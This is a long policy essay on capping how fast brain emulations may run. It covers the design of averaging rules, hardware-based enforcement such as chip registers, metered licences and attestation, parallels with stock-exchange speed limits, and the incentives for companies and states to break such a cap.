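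A distilled copy may have no steps that correspond to brain time, but officials could still compare its working speed with the original person's. If she needs ten hours to write a legal opinion and the copy writes an equally good one in an hour, they might rate the copy at 10×. But the same copy could be only 2× at chess, so a law would have to specify which tasks count. A cap on brain time is therefore exact for detailed emulations but approximate for distilled ones, which are also likely to run fastest.

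### Where to set the limit

The threshold depends on which official tasks need protecting. If a 90-day consultation should give an emulation no more than one subjective year to prepare, the cap can be as high as 4×. If each emulation should have no more time between official decisions than a citizen has, the cap must be 1×. Under a cap of exactly 1×, an emulation that lost an hour to a hardware failure could never legally make it up. With a cap of 1.1×, it could catch up in ten hours.

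Hanson expects about 1,000× to be the typical speed in a society of emulations, so a cap of 1× would slow the typical emulation a thousandfold. He also expects emulations to usually run faster at leisure than at work. A cap that applied only to working hours would therefore miss the hours when they usually run fastest, including any planning they did in their own time.

A cap would not affect emulations that run below it. The retired emulations Hanson describes would run far below it, because running slowly costs less.

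### Peak speed and average speed

Emulations can change speed, so a cap has to specify the period over which speed is averaged. Suppose an operator runs an emulation at 10× for an hour. If the operator then switches it off for the other 23 hours of the day, it lives through 10 hours in 24, an average of 0.42×. If it instead keeps running at 1× for those 23 hours, asleep or awake, it lives through 33 hours, an average of about 1.4×. A 1× cap averaged over each hour would forbid both cases, while one averaged over the day would forbid only the second.

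| What the operator does | Limit on peak speed | Limit on daily average | Limit on yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× for an hour, then off until the next day | broken | kept (0.42×) | kept |
| 10× for an hour, then 1× for 23 hours | broken | broken (1.4×) | depends on other days |
| 1,000× for 8¾ hours, then off for the rest of the year | broken | broken (365×) | kept (1×) |
| 1× in meetings, off between them | kept | kept | kept |

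The third case rules out a yearly average, because the emulation would do a year's thinking in one working day, perhaps the day after a regulator announced an investigation, and still be within the law. The averaging period has to be shorter than the quickest official response that the cap is meant to protect. If an agency can issue an emergency order within two days, a daily average would give the emulation about two subjective days to prepare for it.

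The cap should also apply to any 24-hour period, not only midnight to midnight. Otherwise an operator could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, and an emulation running at 1,000× would live through 48 hours in less than three minutes.

A strict limit on peak speed would forbid things that do no harm. Suppose a computer has enough memory to hold ten emulations and enough processing power to run one of them at 10×. The operator might run each emulation in turn for a tenth of every second. Each would average 1×, but run at 10× during its turn. Even a peak limit therefore has to average speed over some short period, such as a minute.

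A law could combine the two limits, for example by setting a ceiling of 5× in any minute and an average of 1× over any 24 hours. An emulation with an urgent report to finish could then work at 5× for 4.8 hours, experiencing a full day, and stay switched off until its allowance returned. Officials would face at most a day of its thinking in one afternoon.

The compute rate in Aguirre's proposal is also an average. His appendixes define it as the computing used to produce the next output, divided by the time between that output and the last one. This suits a chatbot, whose outputs are easy to identify. An emulation that talked throughout its fast hour would have many short intervals, and its measured rate would be ten times the ordinary rate. If it did the same thinking in silence and the operator held back its answer until the next day, its measured rate would be only 0.42 times the ordinary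 rate.

### Pauses, reruns and merged copies

An operator can pause an emulation between meetings and run it at 1× during them without breaking any of these limits. If its committee meets for an hour each month, the emulation lives through 12 hours in a year and experiences the meetings one after another. The other members have a month to prepare for each meeting, so the emulation has less time to think than they do. This is the reverse of the usual worry about speed, unless the law lets the emulation save its unused time and use it later. A rolling daily limit prevents that because unused time expires after a day.

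Pauses complicate monitoring. According to Grace's account of Hanson's reasoning, a slower emulation saves on computing but needs about the same memory, and this applies equally to a paused one. The operator therefore has a reason to move a paused emulation's state to cheap storage and load a different emulation in its place. The chips then stay busy all day even if no emulation runs for more than an hour. A regulator who watched only the chips could not tell this apart from one emulation running continuously, so enforcing a limit on brain time requires tracking each emulation from machine to machine.

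A speed cap requires a rule for what counts as the same emulation. Bostrom and Shulman list several ways for the amount of conscious experience to grow, including more copies, repeated runs and longer subjective duration. A speed cap limits only the duration of a single line of experience. An operator could save an emulation's state, give it an hour to answer a question, restore the saved state and ask again, a hundred times over. The operator would have a hundred answers, but no version of the emulation would remember more than one of those hours. The cap could reasonably ignore these reruns, as it ignores copies, because they don't lengthen any single line of experience.

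Merging copies could get around a speed cap. Hanson's 1994 essay raises the possibility that people will eventually understand brains well enough to merge copies of a mind. If ten copies each spent an hour at 1× and then merged, the merged emulation might remember ten hours of work done in one. It would be no different in practice from an emulation that had run at 10×, so the law would have to add up the time that the merged copies had lived. Nobody knows how to merge copies of a brain, and a first statute could simply forbid it.

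### Who must obey

The legal duty could fall on the emulation, the operator who runs the software, or the owner of the hardware. The emulation is the weakest choice. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a computation in half the time produces the same amount and quality of experience. If they are right, an emulation without access to an outside clock could not tell that it was speeding. Most emulations also could not slow themselves down unless they controlled their hardware. An emulation that rented a computer and chose its own speed would be liable as an operator.

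Operators know how much brain time each step of their software represents, so a limit on brain time suits them best. Hardware owners know how many calculations their chips perform but often not what the calculations are for, so a limit on the compute rate suits them better. In Aguirre's example of how such limits might work, the custodian of the hardware reports the total computation to a government agency, and chip makers have to build in features that help with verification.

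Aguirre also proposes joint and several liability for the most dangerous AI systems, those that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Under this rule, the law holds all the responsible parties liable for a harm and leaves them to settle the shares among themselves. Applied to a speed cap, it would make a data centre liable for its customers' fast emulations, which would give it a reason to ask for their logs. Some data centres might refuse to run emulations at all, because they would be liable for a speed they cannot measure.

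### Altered and partial emulations

A cap on emulations also needs a definition of "emulation". There is little reason to slow down a scan of a person's visual cortex that sorts photographs at 1,000×, because it makes no plans that officials would need to keep up with. Aguirre's proposal suggests one way to exclude such cases. Its strictest liability applies to systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, and developers can avoid it by showing that a system is narrow, weak or passive. The photograph sorter would qualify as narrow, but a copy of an engineer without her sense of smell would not, because it could still do nearly everything she could.

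An operator could get around a limit on brain time more directly by altering the emulation. Shortening the signal delays between emulated neurons, for example, might let the brain do more thinking in each simulated second while the log still showed 1×. Hanson thinks the scope for this is limited, because people will understand brains too poorly to reorganise them usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. If he is wrong, officials would need to compare altered emulations with the original person, as with distilled copies, or allow only alterations they have tested.

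A speed cap would need to specify which distilled copies it covers. Aguirre's limit on total computing adds the computing used by a larger model to the total of any smaller model trained on its output. A speed cap could similarly cover every program trained on an emulation's behaviour, but this would include almost every new AI if emulations wrote books and AI companies trained their models on them. A workable cap would have to cover a program only if it came from a particular person's emulation and could stand in for that person across most of their work.

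### What stock exchanges do about speed

Stock exchanges have decades of practice with machines that act faster than people. Sandberg describes how delays in automated trading shrank from about a second around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. Fast trading spread largely because it made shares easier to trade and prices more informative, and because the quickest traders profited from it. Its speed also creates dangers. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a message about the 1973 Yom Kippur War, because traders had no time to check what it meant.

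Some exchanges respond with a deliberate delay. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the exchange IEX, which sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre to delay them by 350 millionths of a second. The exchange chose the delay, and the regulator permitted it. Nobody has to inspect the traders' computers, because the delay happens at the one place every order must pass through.

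A government could likewise delay what emulations do without slowing their thinking. It might hold their contracts, court filings or trades for a day before they took effect. This would be much easier to check than brain time, and it would give people a chance to object. But the emulation would keep thinking during the delay, and at 1,000× a one-day wait gives it 2.7 subjective years to prepare for objections. A delay on an exchange works because it only has to cancel a small head start, whereas a cap on emulations has to limit how much they think between official decisions.

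Stock market circuit breakers have a similar limitation. In the United States, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the trading day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts give people time to find out what is happening. For an emulation running at 1,000×, each would last more than ten days. The halt would help the emulation far more than the people, so an emergency brake for emulations would have to stop the emulations themselves.

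Choosing what sets off the brake is harder. Sandberg says trading volume and value are sensible measures for a stock market, but they can miss subtle changes in how prices move together, which may be the real warning of a crisis. Speed would be a worse trigger for emulations, because one running at 50× might be composing music while another at 1× plans a fraud. A speed cap limits how much an emulation can do before anyone notices, but officials cannot use it to identify which emulations to worry about.

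A published trigger can also change the behaviour it measures. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in four days, and the regulator then suspended it, saying investors had hurried to sell as the threshold approached. Emulations that knew what would trigger a halt would have a similar reason to finish their business first, and those running at high speed could do a lot before the halt came.

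## Enforcing a cap through control of hardware

A stock exchange can slow traders down because every order passes through its machines. Emulations would have no such shared system, but each would need chips that somebody had made, sold and installed. Most proposals for limiting powerful AI start with those chips, and a speed cap could use similar methods. However, the methods were designed to track where chips are and how much arithmetic they do, and neither is a measure of how fast an emulation runs.

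### Why the chips

Anyone who holds a program can copy it for almost nothing, alter it in seconds and send it across a border, which nobody can do with an advanced chip. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares large amounts of computing to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and adds that chips, unlike uranium, can have built-in security features.

Very few firms make the most advanced chips or the equipment and memory they need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines required to make these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory used with them. China has its own emerging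 supply chain. The memory makers would matter even more for emulations than for AI, because a detailed emulation's memory needs determine how many chips it requires.

Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from their buildings and power use. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A data centre running a detailed emulation on 20,000 H100s, the forum post's central estimate, would probably be large enough to find.

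### What each mechanism would show

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are chip features that report or restrict how the chip is used. Aguirre's list of them draws on reports from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the RAND Corporation and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews this literature as an engineer and rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working.

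The simplest method is a register of chips. Each advanced chip holds a secret cryptographic key with which it can sign messages, so officials can identify each chip and record who owns it. Officials could use the register to count an operator's chips, but they could work out a maximum speed only if they also knew which program the chips were running. The same 20,000 H100s might run a detailed emulation at about 2× or a distilled copy at over 2,000×. Ansari considers chip registers feasible in the near term.

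Location checks use the same key. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the exchange takes four thousandths of a second there and back, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A late answer is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because networks also add delays. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another chip answer in its place.

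A location check on chips does not measure how fast an emulation runs, but it would help enforce a national cap by showing when an operator had moved chips to a country without a cap. It would not detect an operator sending only the emulation, as data, to chips already in that country.

Under an allow-list, a chip can connect only to other chips that an authority has named. RAND's version permits fast links within a fixed group of chips and only slow links to chips outside it. This limits cluster size, and therefore how much an operator can speed up an emulation by adding chips. Ansari rates such limits as speculative when they are built into the chip, and warns that AI developers are learning to train models across continents over ordinary internet connections.

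Emulations would be harder than AI training to spread across distant chips. At 1×, a step of brain time lasts a tenth of a millisecond, and light in optical fibre travels about 20 kilometres in that time. Chips that hold neighbouring tissue and exchange signals at every step would have to be within that distance of each other, or within 4 kilometres at 5×. An allow-list should therefore constrain emulations better than it constrains AI training.

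A metered licence lets a chip do a set number of calculations, after which the chip stops until an authority sends a new signed permission. Suppose the authority gave a 20,000-chip emulation enough calculations each morning for one day at 1×, or about 10^23 with long-term learning included. At full speed, the chips would use these up in about 11 hours, running the emulation at a little over 2×, and then stop until the next morning. A daily licence therefore limits average speed over the day, while an hourly one comes close to limiting peak speed. Aguirre suggests that licences could also count hours of use, but those would not limit speed.

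Chip designers can choose what happens when a licence lapses. RAND's report describes chips that drop to 1 per cent of their normal performance. An emulation on such chips would keep running, but would live through about one day every six weeks. Ansari also describes a design by Petrie that spreads 10,000 tiny licence-checking circuits across the chip, each able to shut down an essential part of it. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. No working prototype exists. The CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into wide use.

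Aguirre's list also includes a speed limit on the chip itself, but he says little about how to build one. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, offer a design. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, running the main calculations of a language model, and cut back one resource at a time. Making the chip's shared cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 80 per cent while the model was generating text, but had almost no effect while it was reading its prompt. Shrinking the cache slowed prompt reading but had little effect on text generation. The extra circuits are tiny, software cannot access them, and performance settles within 80,000 cycles of a change, which is under a tenth of a millisecond and less than one time step of an emulation at human speed.

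The test covered only language models. An event-driven emulation fetches small pieces of data from scattered places in memory, so a slow cache would probably slow it much as it slows text generation, but nobody has tested this. A throttle also slows whatever the chip is running, so to hold an emulation at 1×, someone would first have to measure its speed.

Attestation, in which a chip cryptographically proves what software it ran and how much, comes closest to providing that measurement. The H100 can already sign reports on its own state, using keys fused into it at the factory. If inspectors had examined an emulation program and fixed the length of its time step, the chips could sign a statement that this program had completed a given number of steps between two readings of a trusted clock. Dividing the simulated time by the clock time would give the speed factor without an estimate of how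 many calculations a second of thought requires.

The same signatures could follow a paused emulation from machine to machine if each saved state carried a signed total of the brain time the emulation had lived. That would deal with operators who swap emulations in and out of the same chips. Both uses extend the published designs for AI training, and both face a practical obstacle. Ansari reports that the protected mode on current GPUs does not yet support workloads spread over several chips, although Nvidia has suggested that a later generation will.

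### An emulation on 20,000 chips

Suppose an operator declares that an emulation on 20,000 H100s is running at 1×, but an inspector suspects 2×. The table lists what the inspector could examine, using the chip figures from the forum post and assuming that the program includes long-term learning.

| Signal | At 1× | At 2× | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the register | 20,000 | 20,000 | size only |
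| Fast memory in use | 1.6 petabytes | 1.6 petabytes | size only |
| Calculations per second | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^18 | speed, blurred by brain activity |
| Share of chip time spent on neurons | 11% | 22% | speed, if the program is known |
| Synchronisations per second | 10,000 | 20,000 | speed, if the step length is known |

The register, the location check, the allow-list and the memory would look the same if the emulation sped up, because the machine would not change.

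The number of calculations per second depends on what the emulation is thinking as well as how fast it runs. Updating the neurons takes about 3 × 10^17 operations per second of brain time, however busy the brain is. Most of the other operations are for synapses, and their number grows with the number of signals the neurons send. If the neurons fired twice as often, the total would rise by about three-quarters with no change in speed. An inspector who had calibrated the meter on a calm emulation could then measure 1.75 times the true speed for an agitated one that was keeping to the limit.

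The timing of network traffic is a better guide to an emulation's speed. Because the chips synchronise at every time step, traffic between them should come in bursts. If each step represents 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, an emulation running at 1× would produce ten thousand bursts a second, whatever it is thinking about. An inspector could count the bursts from outside without reading any of the data. But a program with a time step twice as long would produce half as many bursts at the same speed, and a program that let distant brain regions exchange signals less often would blur the pattern. The count is reliable only for a program that officials have examined, so inspectors would still need attestation to confirm that the chips are running that program.

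H100 chips already have counters for calculations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for a meter but the least secure against a dishonest owner, because engineers built them for debugging and software can access them through the chip's firmware.

Power use is even less informative. It rises when idle chips start working, but the operator might be using them for something other than the emulation. Classifiers that sort jobs by their power, network and memory patterns have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in cooperative data centres, and an emulation would not look like AI training. A method suggested in a RAND analysis identifies AI by its high share of multiply-and-add operations, which run on a chip's matrix units. A detailed brain simulation cannot use those units, so software built to find AI might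 well misclassify it as weather forecasting or molecular physics.

Officials might also be able to limit an emulation's speed by delaying the synchronisation between its chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors restrict the delay and bandwidth between chips, to separate running an AI from training one. A compulsory delay for emulations would work much like the coil of fibre that slows orders at the IEX stock exchange. If each chip needs 11 microseconds to advance its neurons by 100 microseconds of brain time, and must then wait D microseconds to exchange data with other chips, the step takes 11 + D microseconds and the speed factor cannot exceed 100 / (11 + D). A delay of 80 microseconds would cap the speed at about 1.1×.

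Buying more chips would hardly raise the ceiling. With 40,000 chips, the neuron work takes less than 6 microseconds, but the ceiling rises only to about 1.2×, although the chips could perform enough calculations for a little over 4×. Better software could raise it further. If the program needed to exchange signals only once every eight steps, the ceiling for 20,000 chips would rise to 4.8×, which is more than their arithmetic allows, so the delay would no longer limit their speed. An operator could not do this everywhere, because neighbouring tissue has to synchronise at every step, but a regulator would need to know how the program divides the brain before choosing the delay.

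### What exists in late 2026

The chip measures that governments have passed or are close to passing address smuggling, and none would limit how fast a chip runs. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and its politicians want to know where exported chips end up.

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has built a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025 it described the service as optional software to help data centres monitor the performance, temperature and power use of their chips. The Decoder reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from network delay. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that it does not let Nvidia switch chips off. At the end of November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the software,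 and CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts its reach at more than 100,000 processors. Engineers have also tested timed location checks on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The first version, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The version that a House committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 is looser, giving the Commerce Department a year and counting periodic audits of the customer's site as a security mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can move the chips first,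 which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice.

The chip industry's trade association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, he said.

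By early December 2026 the bill had cleared its last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that negotiators expected to release the final text within days. The bill was likely to become law, since Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but it would only locate chips. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. That would be a first step towards metering, although a licence to operate does not limit speed.

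A government could also use human auditors where chips lack the features needed to enforce a cap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limits on how AI companies use their computing, checked by outside auditors with nearly the same access as employees. Such auditors could compare an emulation's time-step log with real time, and they could start before chip makers changed any designs. However, they would have to trust the log, and they could work only in companies required to admit them.

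### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most complete published plan for policing chips is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in November 2025. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

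Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities and hand over a register listing each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and connections. Members would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and to treat broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. The coalition would also monitor chip factories so that new chips were tracked from the time they were made.

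To verify compliance inside the facilities, the draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check. Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors at first because they believe that chip owners could probably bypass the security features in current chips. They expect it to take two to five years to develop features that would hold up against a government cheating in secret.

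An emulation on 20,000 chips would clearly fall under this system, and the draft would let inspectors limit how fast chips calculate. But some of the tools would be awkward to use on emulations. For example, to check an emulation's log by rerunning an hour of it, inspectors would have to put a copy of the emulation through that hour again.

The draft might even forbid emulations that the drafters never considered. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and it defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based "or other search/learning methods". An emulation with long-term memory changes its own synapses as it learns. If that counted as training, an emulation performing 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second of brain time would need approval after a little over two hours of its own time and would pass the banned threshold in less than ten days, whatever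 its speed. A treaty meant to allow emulations at 1× would need a separate rule for them.

### Where control of hardware runs out

Several trends would weaken these controls, the first being the falling price of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 20,000 would cost about $625 million. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of the same computing performance fell by about 30 per cent a year. If that continued for 20 years, the hardware for an emulation would cost about $500,000. Memory and the links between chips have improved more slowly than processing, so the cost of an emulation would probably fall more slowly than this, but within a few decades a small firm could still be able to afford one.

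Ansari warns that the period in which a handful of companies make all the advanced chips may end at about the time the on-chip controls are ready. The timing could be worse for emulations, because Sandberg's simulations put their median arrival date at 2064, which leaves decades to perfect the controls but also for chip-making to spread. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Emulations that arrived sooner would also be easier to police, since they would still need a building full of scarce chips.

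Emulations may also come to need fewer chips. The draft treaty's 16-chip threshold works well against detailed emulations, because 16 H100s could not hold one in memory and, even if they could, would run it at only about 1/600 of human speed. But they could run a distilled copy that needed 10^15 FLOP/s at about 2× human speed, or nearly 16× if it were an ordinary neural network that could use the chips' matrix units. Since nobody would have to declare such a copy, the fastest emulations could be the hardest for officials to find if distillation works.

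Neuromorphic chips that use analogue circuits pose a similar problem, because they perform no arithmetic operations that a regulator could count. The draft treaty covers chips made on manufacturing processes of 28 nanometres or finer. The fast but tiny BrainScaleS-2 chip uses a coarser 65-nanometre process, so it would fall outside the definition. It is too small to be a threat, but a regulator who watched only graphics processors would miss any larger successor built the same way.

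States that stay outside an agreement could run emulations at any speed they liked. Scher and colleagues propose denying them chips and chip-making equipment by default. They point out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has not prevented India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, or North Korea, which left, from building nuclear weapons. Smugglers might supply states outside the agreement anyway. Erich Grunewald, who studies the trade in smuggled chips, told Transformer that some shipments go straight into a data centre and contain 10,000 processors, which is the forum post's low estimate for one human emulation.

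A thief who stole the file of a detailed emulation could do little with it without thousands of chips, so scarce hardware protects even a badly guarded file. But the thief might also steal the use of chips by breaking into somebody else's data centre. Eckersley and Sandberg see the security of processor time as a central question about emulation in general. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over processor time, but likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. A register of chips would not help much against such theft, because it records who owns a chip, not who controls it. Limits built into the chip would work better, since they would apply to the thief as well.

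The strongest political objection is surveillance. Aguirre replies that a limit on AI computing would involve only a few large companies, that chips could report on their use without revealing data or models, and that anyone could inspect the reporting software. He accepts that, within a country, the scheme would look much like nationalising computation. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse their monitoring, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

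Those replies are weaker for a cap on emulations, because enforcing a limit on AI training requires knowing how much a machine has calculated, while enforcing a speed cap would require a record of how long each emulation had lived and where. If emulations could run on small machines, officials would have to watch those too, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Attestation could reduce the intrusion, because a chip can sign a speed reading without disclosing the emulation's thoughts. If the hardware needed renewable licences, whoever renewed them could stop a person's mind by letting one lapse. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several authorities, so that no government could grant or withhold a licence alone.

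## The pressure to break a cap

The more an operator would gain by breaking a speed cap, the more enforcement the cap needs. For most work the gain would be modest, because people need most results by a certain date and pay little extra to have them much sooner. The gain would be very large in a few kinds of work where whoever finishes first gets nearly all of the reward.

### What speed is worth

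Sandberg lists several ways in which faster computing creates value. The simplest is that a faster machine produces more in a year. With emulations, this extra output could cost the operator almost nothing. If the chips stand idle about half the time at 1×, as the forum post's figures suggest, an operator who kept to a 1× cap would pay the same rent for about half the work the chips could do.

Faster emulations also produce results earlier. Sandberg cites Bostrom's view that a discovery moves the arrival of some information to an earlier date, so its value is only what people gain from having the answer in the meantime. If a drug saves 10,000 lives a year, finding it three years earlier saves 30,000 lives, and finding it a week earlier saves about 190. Some results are worthless unless they arrive in time. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them,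 which became possible only when detection, transmission and reaction were all fast enough. Sandberg's other example is inventing an offensive weapon before any defence against it exists.

Speed also gives people more control over when a project succeeds or fails. An emulation running at 100× could tell its employer within about a week whether two years of theoretical work would lead anywhere. Sandberg notes that projects with predictable dates are less risky.

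In an ordinary market, each competitor would speed up until going faster cost more than it earned. Sandberg points out that when the fastest competitor takes most of the reward, it makes sense to run faster than is efficient, at least for a while, because slower rivals drop out of the market. Bostrom's account of discovery helps explain why this is wasteful. If two companies would find the same drug a week apart, the winner's speed gets the drug to the public one week sooner, but the winner gets the whole patent. Each company therefore has a reason to spend far more on speed than that speed is worth to anyone else.

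### The race in high-frequency trading

In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago. It cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. By the time *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) described the cable, microwave links had made it obsolete by cutting the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds.

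Traders wanted the cable because two investments that track the S&P 500 share index trade in different cities, futures contracts in Chicago and a fund in New York. When the price of one jumps, the price of the other is out of date for an instant, and the fastest trader can profit from the difference. Budish and colleagues found that these opportunities lasted a median of 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 thousandths in 2011. The profit on each one hardly changed, so faster trading had only raised the speed needed to capture it. They put the total profit at about $75 million a year. They call the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. Ordinary investors pay for the race through worse prices.

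Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured such races across a whole market. They obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed orders, which show who lost each race. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made an average profit of about £2. But the races made up 22 per cent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. They estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets.

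These races show that when a tiny lead wins a prize, rivals will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a lead no customer would notice. Fast emulations would not win the races themselves. An emulation running at 1,000× would take about 200 millionths of a second to react, at least twenty times the usual winning margin, and a simple program would beat it.

These races also give operators a reason to want a cap. Only relative speed matters in them, so a cap that slowed everyone equally would leave competitors in about the same positions and save them the expense of running faster. But each operator would do even better by being the only one to break the cap.

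Budish and colleagues propose reducing the reward for speed instead of policing it. An exchange would collect orders for, say, one second and then settle them together at a single price. A lead of a thousandth of a second would be worth only a thousandth as much as it is now. A patent office could similarly treat all applications filed in the same three months as simultaneous, which would reduce the reward for finishing a few days early. This would do less to offset the advantage of an emulation that had spent ten extra subjective years on its application, because that application would probably also be better.

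### Where the gain is largest

If cost is proportional to speed, running one emulation at 1,000× for 3.65 days costs the same as running it at 1× for ten years, and it does ten years' work either way. If the work can be divided among copies, a thousand of them running at 1× could also finish in 3.65 days without breaking the cap. But if each step depends on the one before, the work can only finish sooner if the emulation runs faster.

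The speed an operator needs is the length of the sequential work divided by the calendar time available.

| Time until the deadline | Speed needed for ten years of sequential work |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1× |
| 2 years | 5× |
| 1 year | 10× |
| 1 month | 120× |
| 3.65 days | 1,000× |

If the forum post is right that early emulations could run at about 5× at most, they could meet only the first two deadlines, regardless of the legal speed limit.

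The pressure to break a cap is strongest where the work is sequential and there is a deadline, as in weapons programmes and research races. A government that expects a rival to have a new weapon within a year can't wait ten years for its own. But tests and construction would still take calendar time even if emulations ran faster, so the temptation is greatest when the product is information, such as a battle plan, hacking software or a way to break a code.

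Such work already happens without laboratories. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an article from the news site Axios, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The value of a practical attack would depend heavily on when it was found because, as Sandberg notes, most secrets matter less as time passes.

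Businesses would also feel a milder, constant pressure to run emulations faster, because some work is hard to divide when one person has to keep track of all of it. Hanson describes a company of 256 workers in teams of four, each with its own supervisor. Above the 64 supervisors it needs another 21 managers in three layers, and messages get lost between layers. One manager running at about 21× could replace all 21 for roughly the same computing cost. Under a 1× cap, the company would have to keep the layers and their communication problems, even if it were not in a race.

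### When obeying pays

A company that cares only about money will obey a cap if the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from breaking it. If it would gain $500 million and has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $2.5 billion to deter it.

Speed can lower the chance of detection, because a faster run ends sooner. Suppose a company would gain $500 million by finishing ten years of sequential work before its rivals, and inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of noticing an illegal run on each day it lasts.

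| Speed | Length of the run | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1 year | 97% | $0.5 billion |
| 100× | 36.5 days | 31% | $1.6 billion |
| 1,000× | 3.65 days | 3.6% | $13.9 billion |

The worst violation is the hardest to deter in this example. In practice, a run at 1,000× would be easier to notice than one at 10× because it would need far more hardware. The difference in deterrence would therefore probably be smaller than in the table. Signed records of each emulation's brain time would reduce it further, because an inspector could discover a run long after it ended.

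Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay also adds no deterrence, so a $13.9 billion penalty deters a company worth $2 billion no more than a $2 billion penalty would. Governments would then have to improve detection or threaten something else, such as prison for the managers or loss of the licence to run emulations. They could also reduce the gain from breaking the cap by cancelling patents on anything an illegal run discovered. In the example, that would reduce the extra penalty needed at each speed by $500 million.

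### Two states

No court can reliably fine a powerful state, so a cap agreed between two states needs another deterrent. The table gives made-up values for one of them, state A, in two situations, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers.

| Outcome | A mainly wants to win | A mainly fears losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the cap | 3 | 3 |
| Only A breaks it | 4 | 2 |
| Only B breaks it | 0 | 0 |
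| Both break it | 1 | 1 |

If A mainly wants to win, it does better by breaking the cap whatever B does. If B also mainly wants to win, both break the cap and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Budish and colleagues describe among trading firms. A and B could escape it only if breaking the cap carried an expected loss of more than 1, perhaps from sanctions or from the other side speeding up in reply.

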